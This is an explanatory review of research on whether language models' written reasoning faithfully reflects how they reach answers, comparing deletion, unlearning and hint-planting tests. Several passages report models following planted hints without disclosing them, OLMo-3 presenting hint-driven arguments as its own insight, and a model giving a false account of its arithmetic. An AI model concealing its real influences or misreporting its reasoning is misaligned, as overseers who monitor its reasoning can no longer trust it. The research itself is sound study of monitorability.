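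The researchers then measured how the models' internal activity differed between silent recoveries and ordinary answers. Adding this difference to Qwen3-4B's activity raised its accuracy on the damaged GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. These results support the view that the models actively correct errors.

However, inserted errors may be easier for a model to correct than its own. When the R1 models' own reasoning reached a wrong conclusion on GSM8K, with no error inserted, they gave the right final answer in only about 7% to 11% of cases. A model can easily catch a slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 that it would not have made, but its own errors may come from something it does not know. Results from inserted errors are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles its own mistakes.

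In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used early answering on the full DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut the reasoning at many points and made the model answer. They also trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and had another language model judge whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, the forced answers and the probe were accurate almost from the start, long before the reader could find an answer in the text. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The table gives the average difference in rate of improvement between the probe or forced answers and the reader, so a value near 0 means that they improved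 at about the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Comparing the model with a reader is fairer than using early answering alone. If a model reaches an answer early and writes it down at once, a reader can find it at the same point where forcing an answer reveals it, so the model isn't penalized for reaching it early. The results also match Lanham and colleagues' findings on difficulty and model size. On MMLU, the largest R1 model reached its answer earlier than the smaller ones.

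### Reasoning in two dimensions

All these tests measure how much the answer depends on the text. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) instead tests whether the answer depends on the right parts of it. A language model first links each step, and the final answer, to a smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. In Mia's problem, the answer follows from the line 20 + 7 = 27.

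Liu and colleagues then measure how much the earlier steps help the model predict what it writes next. D₂ is the information that comes from the supporting steps, and D₁ is the further information that comes from all other earlier steps. The score is

unfaithfulness = D₁ / (D₁ + D₂).

If the supporting steps supply 0.9 units of information and the others add 0.1, unfaithfulness is 0.1. Halving both amounts leaves the score unchanged, so a model that depends only weakly on its text does not automatically count as unfaithful. But if a model ignores its text completely, both amounts are zero and the score is undefined.

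The method can still disadvantage holistic judgment, because the map keeps only a smallest set of steps sufficient for the conclusion. If eleven steps support a conclusion and any six would be enough, the map links the conclusion to only six. If the other five raise the model's confidence further, the method counts their effect as unfaithful, even though all eleven are good reasons.

Liu and colleagues tested five models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that each require several facts. The unfaithfulness of the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty about that answer, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Unfaithfulness over the whole text showed no clear link with this uncertainty. The measure itself may produce part of the link for final answers, because when the supporting steps already make a model certain, the other steps can add little.

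This agrees with an earlier result in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025). Answers stayed the same with and without reasoning mostly when the model already held a strong belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when its belief was weak. Counting unchanged answers as unfaithful would therefore find the most unfaithfulness on strong-belief questions, where it was less common.

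Neither version of Liu and colleagues' score was consistently linked to correctness. In the largest model, wrong answers were slightly more faithful than right ones on both mathematics sets and somewhat less faithful on the factual questions. This is compatible with the strong correlation that Bentham and colleagues found across models and tasks, because Liu and colleagues compared answers from the same model. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the new score is not just another measure of accuracy. The five models were ordinary assistants, so it is not yet known whether the results hold for reasoning models.

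### The case for the tests

Defenders of these tests can accept all three explanations for an unchanged answer and still conclude that a model that answers $27 after the text has led to $31 did not simply take its answer from the text. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such experiments together rule out the theory that a model's answer depends only on its written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues make the weaker claim that when reasoning does not change the answer, there is "no strong reason to believe" that it is faithful.

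Silent corrections matter to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning. The correction may be mathematically sound, but the reader sees a wrong calculation followed by a right answer and cannot tell where the answer came from. A model that can correct an error without writing the correction down may be able to do other things without writing them down too.

The defense gives a stronger reason to doubt that the text is a complete explanation than to doubt that it is accurate. The LessWrong post cites an objection from the blogger nostalgebraist that the text can be faithful without the answer depending only on it, and vice versa. For example, a model could do Mia's sum internally and then write down exactly the steps it used. Cutting the text would not change the answer, but the text would still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues also accept that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

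The defense does not cover open corrections. When GPT-4 points out an inserted error and redoes the calculation, its answer follows from the completed text, which includes the correction. This lowers its score on the test because the test compares the new answer with the original one. Researchers could avoid this by checking whether the answer follows from the completed text. That would separate open corrections from silent ones, but a person or another model would have to read every response.

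## Unused or redundant reasoning steps

Basu and Chakraborty test faithfulness by deleting one sentence of a model's written reasoning at a time. A model that ignores its reasoning scores zero, but so does a model that writes two good arguments for the same answer, because deleting a sentence from one argument leaves the other intact. Their test is therefore the clearest example of a faithfulness metric that favors concentrated reasoning over holistic judgment.

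### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty gave 16 models up to six tasks, which covered film reviews, school mathematics, news topics, medicine, common sense and school science. They told each model to think step by step, split its response into sentences and ignored very short ones. They then ran the model twice more for each sentence, showing it the question with all the other sentences to measure necessity and with that sentence alone to measure sufficiency. The score is

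score = step necessity × (1 − step sufficiency).

In one paper's example, a model writes six sentences about a review. Deleting either of two sentences changes the answer, and one sentence alone is enough to recover it, so the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or 0.28.

The table gives step necessity for four models.

| Model | Film reviews | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 4% |
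| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 40% | 91% |
| o4-mini | 88% | 88% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored under 15% on all six tasks, while o4-mini scored between 74% and 88% on every task except medicine. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most frontier models write reasoning they do not use. They think the difference comes from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which rewards a model for good solutions.

They also compare accuracy with and without reasoning, and combine the two results into three labels.

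| Label | Accuracy gain from reasoning | Step necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | More than 20 points | More than 20% |
| Scaffolding | More than 20 points | 20% or less |
| Decorative | 20 points or less | 20% or less |

Redundancy lowers this score twice because the score penalizes a sentence that is sufficient on its own, whereas input attribution does not penalize a sufficient cue. If two sentences each give the answer, step necessity is 0 and step sufficiency is 1, so both factors in the formula are zero.

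The sufficiency run also gives the model the question, so a capable model may recover its answer whatever the sentence contains. On school science, Claude recovered its answer from 94% of single sentences, and its accuracy there was also 94%. The recovery rate may reflect Claude's knowledge of science more than the content of the sentences.

Basu and Chakraborty tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on 400 artificial problems: reviews with one telling word, reviews with two or three opposing signals, items to classify by three independent features, and chains of three or four calculations. Necessity was mostly low where the cues agreed and higher where they conflicted. A model that counts cues would produce this pattern. If three cues all favor "positive", removing any one leaves the answer unchanged. If the cues split two to one, removing one of the two creates a tie, which could change the answer. The model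 would reason the same way in both cases, but only the second response could earn a high necessity score.

### High scores from unreliable answers

Random answers also score well. Suppose a model's replies are so garbled that the software reading them picks one of four options at random. Deleting a sentence then changes the recorded answer 75% of the time, and a single sentence fails to recover it 75% of the time. The score is 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56, twice the score in the film review example.

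During the study, the software first recorded Claude as 27% accurate on news topics, with a necessity of 73%. Random answers among the four topics would give 25% accuracy and 75% necessity. After Basu and Chakraborty fixed the software, accuracy rose to 86% and necessity fell to 3.5%.

Some of the remaining results look similar. On news topics, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a necessity of 76%, a sufficiency of 25% and an accuracy of only 36%. Basu and Chakraborty list 17 results for the tasks other than film reviews and mathematics. Accuracy ranges from 81% to 94% in the eight with necessity under 10%, and from 26% to 80% in the other nine. Some of these models may depend heavily on their reasoning and still make mistakes, but unstable or misread answers would also produce high necessity.

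The result for o4-mini on film reviews is harder to believe. There are only two possible answers, and the review stays in the prompt. If every reply contained an answer, o4-mini would have reversed its verdict 88% of the time after losing one sentence of its own commentary. Its overall score of 0.87 also implies that it recovered its original verdict from only about 1% of single sentences, when guessing would recover it half the time. Replies with no readable verdict would explain both figures, if the software counted them as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty say a content filter led them to avoid film reviews when testing o4-mini for sycophancy.

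### The redundancy bound

Basu and Chakraborty answer the objection about redundancy with what they call a redundancy bound. Suppose a model has k independent routes to its answer, each sufficient alone. Deleting one sentence can disrupt at most one route, or 1/k of them, so they infer that step necessity is at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity on film reviews is 0.1%, which they say implies at least 1,000 routes. They reject redundancy as an explanation for the low score because deciding whether a review is favorable doesn't require that many.

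If necessity is at most 1/k, where k is the number of routes, then k is at most 1/necessity. A necessity of 0.1% therefore means that there are at most 1,000 routes, and there could be only two or three. Their paper states this bound correctly just before it draws the opposite conclusion.

Two routes to an answer are enough to reduce necessity to zero. Basu and Chakraborty ran the models at a setting that makes answers as repeatable as possible, and their theory assumes that the same text always produces the same answer. Suppose a model writes "The reviewer calls the script superb" and "The reviewer plans to see the film again", and either sentence is enough for the answer "positive". Deleting either sentence leaves the other, so the answer never changes. Adding more routes would make no further difference.

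Their conclusion would follow if the model chose one of its k routes at random and failed whenever the deleted sentence was on that route, because necessity would then equal 1/k. But such a model would have to make no use of the other routes, even though they were still intact.

If a model can judge a film review directly, even one written argument gives it a second way to reach the answer. GPT-5.4 wrote an average of 6.9 sentences per review, so a necessity of 0.1% over 500 reviews would mean that only three or four of about 3,450 sentence deletions changed its answer. That would be unsurprising for a competent model that could still see the review, whether or not it used its written reasoning.

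Basu and Chakraborty also prove that, under certain assumptions, step necessity equals the average causal effect of deleting a sentence. This does not answer the objection about redundancy, because the theorem covers deleting one sentence while all the others remain. When either of two routes is sufficient for the answer, the effect of that deletion is zero. Their information-based version has the same limitation, since it counts a sentence only if it adds information beyond what the others provide.

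### Steps that matter only together

Kimi-K2.5's results on school mathematics show how the effect of removing one sentence can differ from the effect of removing all of them. Its accuracy was 94 points higher with reasoning than without, but deleting a single sentence changed the answer only 1% of the time. Its solutions averaged 5.5 sentences, so if single deletions captured everything the sentences contributed, reasoning would have raised accuracy by only about 5 or 6 points.

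Mia's bill for the pens and the notebook shows how this can happen. A model writes three sentences:

1. The pens cost 5 × 4 = 20 dollars.
2. With the notebook, that makes 20 + 7 = 27 dollars.
3. Mia pays $27.

The second and third sentences both contain the total, so deleting any one of the three sentences still leaves the total in another. Step necessity is therefore zero, even though a model that can do only one operation at a time would fail if all three were missing.

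That model also needed every sentence when it wrote the solution, because it took the number 20 from the first sentence and 27 from the second. The deletion test can't detect this because it removes a sentence after the solution is written and keeps everything the model wrote based on that sentence.

Basu and Chakraborty call Kimi's mathematical reasoning scaffolding, which they define as reasoning that helps a model answer correctly but does not describe how it reaches the answer. The numbers support the claim that the reasoning helps, but they don't show that it fails to describe how Kimi reaches its answers. We would also expect low necessity if Kimi did the calculation in the text and repeated the results.

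The 94-point gain may be an overestimate. It implies that Kimi solved at most 6% of school problems without reasoning, although Claude Opus 4.5 can solve many competition problems that way. Part of the gain could come from how the researchers prompted for direct answers or read them. Even a much smaller gain would be far larger than the single-sentence effects.

### When reasoning adds no accuracy

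The evidence that a model doesn't actually use its written reasoning is stronger when it does equally well without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 was one point less accurate on film reviews when it reasoned first. It can evidently judge a review without writing out steps, so the steps it does write may not affect its answers.

A model that is equally accurate with and without its reasoning may still use that reasoning when it is present. Not using it isn't always a fault, either. Basu and Chakraborty accept that a model should recall the capital of France when asked for it, but they object when a model recalls an answer and then presents a derivation as its source.

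To look for internal evidence, they measured attention from the answer to the reasoning in three small open models. They compared the original text with a version in which the sentences were shuffled, assuming that attention would change with the order if the model reads the content. Attention hardly changed in Qwen3-0.6B, although its step necessity on mathematics was 55%. It changed clearly on four of five tasks in the larger Qwen3-8B, and they write that this model reads its reasoning even when that reasoning is decorative by their measure. Attention is weak evidence of use, but here it does not match necessity in either direction.

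Tests that insert errors give a different estimate of how often models ignore reasoning steps than tests that only delete steps. Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* tested eleven frontier models with false arithmetic, reversed logic, swapped facts and deleted steps. In about a fifth of the trials, the answer stayed the same even though the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand. In Basu and Chakraborty's study, deleting a single step left the answers of several models unchanged more than 90% of the time. The two studies differ in other ways too, but one would expect deletions to have less effect than errors because a missing step is easier to fill in than a contradiction is to resolve.

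### Testing a step with its context weakened

One way to detect a redundant step is to damage the steps that could replace it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, do this with the True-Thinking Score. They cut the reasoning off after the step they want to test and prompt for the final result. This removes the later sentences that might repeat the step's content. They then make small random changes to the numbers in the step and record how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects:

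True-Thinking Score = ½ (|effect with context intact| + |effect with context altered|).

Suppose a model works out Mia's bill and then adds the check "27 − 7 = 20, which is 5 × 4." The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers $27.

| Earlier steps | Check intact | Check altered | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Altered | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

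The score is 0.31. A test with only the intact context would give 0.02 and suggest that the model had ignored the check.

Many steps score close to zero even with this allowance for redundancy. On competition-style mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues found scores of 0.005 or less for nearly 60% of steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. A score that low means the two effects add up to at most one percentage point. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. So redundancy in the text probably doesn't explain all low scores on deletion tests.

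Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of its reasoning steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps first. This supports the view that the low-scoring steps were unused. If they had only been backups for one another, removing them together should have hurt accuracy. Some may still have been backups for steps that remained.

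The models' internal activity also differs between high-scoring and low-scoring steps. Zhao and colleagues subtracted the average activity at low-scoring steps from the average at high-scoring steps. They then took cases in which a model had answered correctly despite an altered step, and added this difference to its activity at that step. If the model had been ignoring the step, the change might make it follow the error. On one set of competition problems, a distilled Qwen-2.5 model switched to a wrong answer in 55% of cases, compared with 1.5% for a pattern derived from single-step deletion scores and 4% for a random pattern. The advantage was much smaller in a Llama model, at 17.6% against 10.5% for the deletion-based pattern.

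Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate and mainly suited to mathematics. It changes numbers, so it is less clear how it would apply to a verbal judgment that weighs several considerations. It also leaves the question in place, so a model that can solve the problem directly may not need any of the steps.

### The smallest sufficient set of steps

Another approach is to delete steps until the answer changes. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* defines a minimal core as the smallest set of steps that preserves the model's answer. The paper acknowledges that interchangeable steps can each get a low necessity score even if together they support the answer.

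The core differs between cases that look the same when steps are deleted one at a time. For the last three rows of the table, we assume that the model cannot answer from the question alone.

| Written reasoning | Single deletions that change the answer | Minimal core |
|---|---|---|
| The model ignores it | None | Empty |
| Two sentences, either enough | None | One sentence |
| Eleven reasons, any six enough | None | Six reasons |
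| A chain in which every step is needed | All | The whole chain |

Checking every set of steps is impractical, because ten steps have 1,024 subsets. The researchers start with the full text and delete the step that seems to matter least, as long as the answer stays the same. After each deletion, they recalculate how much each remaining step matters, and they stop when no more steps can be deleted. The remaining set may be larger than the smallest possible one, but every step in it is necessary once the other steps have been deleted.

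The procedure removed an average of 46% of the steps across six benchmarks and four models. The shortened reasoning gave the original answer 86% of the time. Under the procedure's rule this should be 100%, so some answers presumably varied between runs.

They also removed fixed fractions of the steps in three ways. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over four of the benchmarks.

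| How they chose the steps to remove | 40% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 57% | 47% |
| Lowest single-step necessity first | 77% | 70% |
| Recalculating after each deletion | 84% | 79% |

Removing half the steps at random changed more than half of the answers, so these models did depend on their written reasoning. Recalculating the ranking after steps were removed worked better than ranking them once. This is expected if some steps are backups for others, because a backup becomes necessary once the other step is gone, and a single ranking can't account for that change.

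On school mathematics, GPT-5 wrote an average of 9.8 steps, of which 3.8 formed the core. Basu and Chakraborty found that deleting a single sentence changed GPT-5.4's answer 9% of the time on the same dataset. The models and prompts differ, but the two results are compatible. Several steps can be necessary when only the core remains, even though the full solution contains a replacement for nearly all of them.

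The steps in a minimal core may not be the ones the model used. If a model gives eleven reasons and any six are enough for its answer, there are 462 minimal cores, and the search returns only one. The search can also return a single sentence that states the answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* therefore first tests each step alone with five sampled completions, and flags it as a "shortcut step" if it is sufficient in at least four.

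When the researchers gave one model's core to another model, the answer stayed the same 85% of the time, compared with 88% for the full text and 64% for a random selection of the same length. So the core contains information that other capable models can use, but this doesn't make it a record of how the original model reached its answer.

### Unlearning a step

Deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning leaves the knowledge behind it in the model's weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, try to remove that knowledge. For each sentence, they start from the original model and train it to assign that sentence a lower probability, changing only part of its feed-forward layers. Then they ask the question again and have the model answer without writing any reasoning. If the answer changes,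 they conclude that the sentence described something the model relied on.

One of their measures is the drop in the probability of the original answer after a sentence is unlearned. The other counts the whole explanation as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer. To check that the training had not simply damaged the model, they asked it 20 other questions from the same dataset, and 95% to 99.5% of those answers stayed the same, depending on the model and dataset.

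This method suits cases where a model can answer directly, without reasoning, which are the cases where step necessity is hardest to interpret. It tests whether the written explanation matches the knowledge behind the direct answer. It would be much less useful for Kimi's mathematics, because Kimi gave hardly any correct direct answers.

Redundancy affects this test too. Tutek and colleagues give three possible reasons for an unchanged answer: the training failed to remove the knowledge, the model had several valid routes to the answer, or the explanation was unfaithful. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, a caution that the labels "decorative" and "scaffolding" lack.

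The score can also be too high. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with irrelevant sentences of similar length. In one example, Llama-3 8B chose eyeglasses as an object that refracts light. Unlearning "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light" changed its answer, but so did unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

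| What Llama-3 8B unlearned | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning steps | 36.3% |
| The same steps with the words shuffled | 24.7% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 22.1% |

So only about 14 of the 36 points are specific to the content of the reasoning. The gap was much smaller in a 70-billion-parameter model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models may have more "detour" routes to an answer, but they did not test this. If they are right, unlearning one sentence at a time would make larger models look less faithful for the same reason that deleting one sentence does.

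### Step removal and human labels

*FaithCoT-Bench* lets researchers check step removal directly against human judgments. It contains over 1,000 pieces of reasoning by four models on logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. Two experts labeled each piece as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they could not resolve. They looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as explanations that mention only the evidence for one option and skipped steps, the most common sign.

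The benchmark reports an F1 score for each detection method. This score is high only if a method finds most of the unfaithful cases and raises few false alarms. The table gives averages over the four models.

| Method | Logic | Misconceptions | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 31 | 35 | 25 | 37 |
| Removing steps | 33 | 45 | 32 | 34 |
| Adding mistakes | 40 | 46 | 52 | 41 |
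| Language model as judge | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 |

Removing steps was barely better than guessing, and on biology it was slightly worse. The researchers call such tests "unreliable when reasoning contains redundancy or loose connections". Adding mistakes worked best on algebra, where each line usually depends on the one before.

The judge has an advantage partly because it looked for the same kind of evidence as the experts who provided the labels. Neither could see inside the model, so both looked for suspicious signs in the text. The labels are evidence about faithfulness, but they do not show what the model computed.

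*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* examined 633 of the labeled cases from Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. It used the benchmark's own step-removal score, which averages the change in the answer's probability as each step is removed. A randomly chosen faithful case scored higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only 35% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Average step-removal score | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
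|---|---|---|
| Labeled faithful | 0.230 | 0.371 |
| Labeled unfaithful | 0.405 | 0.397 |

Reasoning that was both correct and faithful scored lowest. The audit's proposed explanation is that a model that really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, while a rationalization attached to a fixed answer fails when a step is removed. In the first case, the model's own ability makes the step redundant, even if the text contains no second argument.

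This is the strongest evidence so far that a faithfulness metric can penalize good reasoning, but it only partly supports the claim that such metrics favor concentrated reasoning over holistic judgment. A model that can redo a calculation is not necessarily weighing many cues, and the audit did not measure how concentrated the reasoning was.

The labels may also have influenced the result. Annotators could probably tell whether an answer was right, and the audit found that a wrong answer alone predicted the "unfaithful" label better than any of the automatic metrics. The audit counted wrong answers in 69% of unfaithful cases, while the figures in the benchmark's paper give 52%. But the reversal was just as strong among correct answers, where faithful cases scored higher only 33% of the time. Among wrong answers, the metric did about as well as chance. The correct-answer result is based on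 74 unfaithful cases, and the reversal largely disappeared on the biology questions.

The audit found the same reversal in a second set of cases, whose labels came from an experiment instead of annotators. In the "unfaithful" cases, the model first answered wrongly, then correctly after a hint that its reasoning never mentioned. In the "faithful" cases, it solved the problem without help. Faithful cases had higher step-removal scores than unfaithful ones 39% of the time for Llama and 25% for Qwen. The audit presents this as support for its explanation more than as independent evidence, because a model can more easily redo a missing step on a problem it could already solve.

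## Tests that plant a hint

The tests described so far damage a model's written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Another popular test changes the question instead. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one that favors a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the researcher infers that the hint influenced it and counts its reasoning as unfaithful unless the reasoning mentions the hint.

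Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, every worked example in the prompt had its correct answer in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position for the new question. Their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong options and never mentioned the pattern.

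### Disclosure rates

Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention hints much more often than non-reasoning models.

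In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 exam and science questions. Five kinds of written hint produced 10,276 switched answers. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as relying on the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure and possible updates to the model.

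The definition matters a lot. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same cases with a second method. It accepted any text containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor suggested", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | Switched answers | Disclosed, phrases first | Disclosed, Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
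| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

When the hint was the professor's opinion, 883 texts passed under the phrase method but failed under Sonnet, while only two did the reverse. Most of the 883 mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified their arguments as not depending on the professor's view. The choice of method also changes how the models rank, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the phrase method and seventh under Sonnet.

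Some of the low rates may come from switches that the hint did not cause, so an accurate explanation would not mention the hint as a cause. With the hint about an earlier answer, only 650 of 5,976 answers (11%) switched to the hinted option. If 3% of answers would have switched by chance, these would make up more than a quarter of the 650. The same number of chance switches would make up only about 6% of the cases with the stolen answer key.

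In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) correct for this by subtracting how often a model picks the hinted option when it gets no hint. They tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could already answer. When an answer was planted in the metadata, the rate of switching to it without disclosing the hint exceeded this baseline by 3 percentage points in the two best models and by 38 in GPT-5.5.

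They also tried hints that the model had to work out. For example, if A is 0, B is 1 and so on, (X + D) mod 4 is 26 mod 4, or 2, which points to option C. With these hints, undisclosed switching fell close to the baseline for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them but nearly always showed the calculation, which counted as disclosure. The need to write out calculations that a model can't do silently may explain some of this, but not all of it, because the models also tended to write out hints that they could have decoded silently. *Unspoken Hints*, a study of GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash, likewise found that models often mention hints written as equations.

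### Incomplete and false accounts

Suppose a model diagnoses a swollen toe as an infection. When the prompt adds "The referring doctor suspects gout", the model switches to gout. It might write either of these explanations:

- "The patient's uric acid is high and the big toe is swollen, which fits gout."
- "The patient has no fever, which rules out an infection."

Both explanations leave out the doctor's remark, so the hint test gives them the same score. But the first could still be a true account of part of the computation, if the model used the uric acid and the swelling. The second is false if the missing fever played no part and the model mentioned it only to justify the switch.

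Dhoot and colleagues found a similar contrast between stages of training in OLMo-3, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the model often worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata indicated a different one, and openly switched to it. One response read, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, the model followed hints less often (15% of the time, down from 19%), but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present that as its own insight. The share of followed hints that it concealed rose from 43% to 57%.

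A model can also give a false account without any hint. Barez and colleagues cite research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses one route to estimate the rough size of the sum and others to work on it more exactly. When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. It had ample room for a better description, so compression doesn't explain the false account.

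False accounts are harder to find than missing hints, because the researcher doesn't know what to look for. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for competition mathematics solutions that reach the right answer through a blatantly illogical step. They asked the models to grade their own solutions in a separate conversation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions where reviewers had confirmed such a step, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56, so the result is weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the strongest models know when they are being illogical.

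### The argument from incompleteness

Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The test calls reasoning unfaithful if it omits a hint that changed the answer.
2. A language model computes its answer in many components at once, but a text has to present one step after another.
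3. Any readable text must therefore compress the computation and leave out some of what influenced it.
4. A text can omit an influence and still be accurate about the part of the computation it describes.
5. So a missing hint does not by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful.

They add that they are not claiming all written reasoning is faithful.

The conclusion follows, but the fact that a text has to omit most influences (premise 3) doesn't explain why it omits a planted hint. A hint is about the easiest influence to report, since a model can do it in ten words. The reasoning models that Young tested typically wrote between 800 and 4,000 tokens, and the ones that wrote more did not consistently disclose more. OLMo-3-7B wrote the longest texts and ranked tenth of twelve for disclosure, while GPT-OSS-120B wrote some of the shortest and ranked second.

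Zaman and Srivastava ran three experiments to support their argument. They tested three small models (Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-3 4B) and repeated most of the work on two larger ones. The questions came from two science sets and one set of multi-step general knowledge questions. The hints were a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the correct option in the examples and the hinted option in the question. For the small models, the hint test flagged about 80% or more of the texts in every setting, and nearly all of them when the hint was metadata or black squares.

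### Other tests on the flagged texts

The first experiment also ran two other tests on the flagged texts. Lanham and colleagues' filler test replaces the reasoning with dots. Tutek and colleagues' method makes the model unlearn one sentence at a time. In both tests, a text counts as faithful if the answer changes. The totals below add up Zaman and Srivastava's counts over all tasks and hints.

| Model | Faithful on the filler test | Faithful on the unlearning test |
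|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 41% | 76% |
| Llama-3 8B | 48% | 77% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 24% | 26% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 26% | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 4% | Not tested |

More than half of the flagged texts pass another test in some models, but hardly any do in the largest model. The figures for Llama-3 8B cover only 273 of its 2,503 flagged texts. The filler test could not use the others, mostly because they were empty or degenerate, and an empty text is hard to defend as a compressed account.

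Passing these tests shows that the text, or the knowledge behind it, affected the answer, but not that the text is accurate. If the false remark about fever helped lead the model to diagnose gout, replacing it with dots could change the diagnosis, and the remark would count as faithful under the filler test. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that unlearning irrelevant sentences can also change answers, so the unlearning figures may be too high.

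The second experiment measured how much of the hint's effect passes through the text. Here p(question, text) is the probability of the hinted answer, given a version of the question and a piece of reasoning:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original text) − p(plain question, original text)

indirect effect = p(plain question, text written after the hint) − p(plain question, original text).

Suppose the probability of "gout" is 0.10 with the plain question and the original text. Adding only the doctor's remark raises it to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Swapping in only the new text raises it to 0.50, so the indirect effect is 0.40. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, even though the texts did not mention the professor. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect with the metadata hint, and usually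 smaller with the black-squares hint.

This is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer. The hint changed the argument, which changed the answer. The forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes this pattern as hidden information nudging choices within the reasoning. But a reader still can't see what led the model to the argument. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the hinted text treats an "electrical path" as a physical path that must be kept clear. That bad argument may well have caused the answer, but the model made it because of the hint.

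### Disclosure over repeated attempts

The third experiment gave each model more attempts. If a text leaves out the hint only because it has to be selective, Zaman and Srivastava reason, another attempt may select differently and include it. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the n responses that switched to the hinted answer. If c of these mention the hint, then

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

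where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k responses drawn at random all omit the hint, so faithful@k is the chance that at least one mentions it. They average this over questions, leaving out those with fewer than 32 switched responses.

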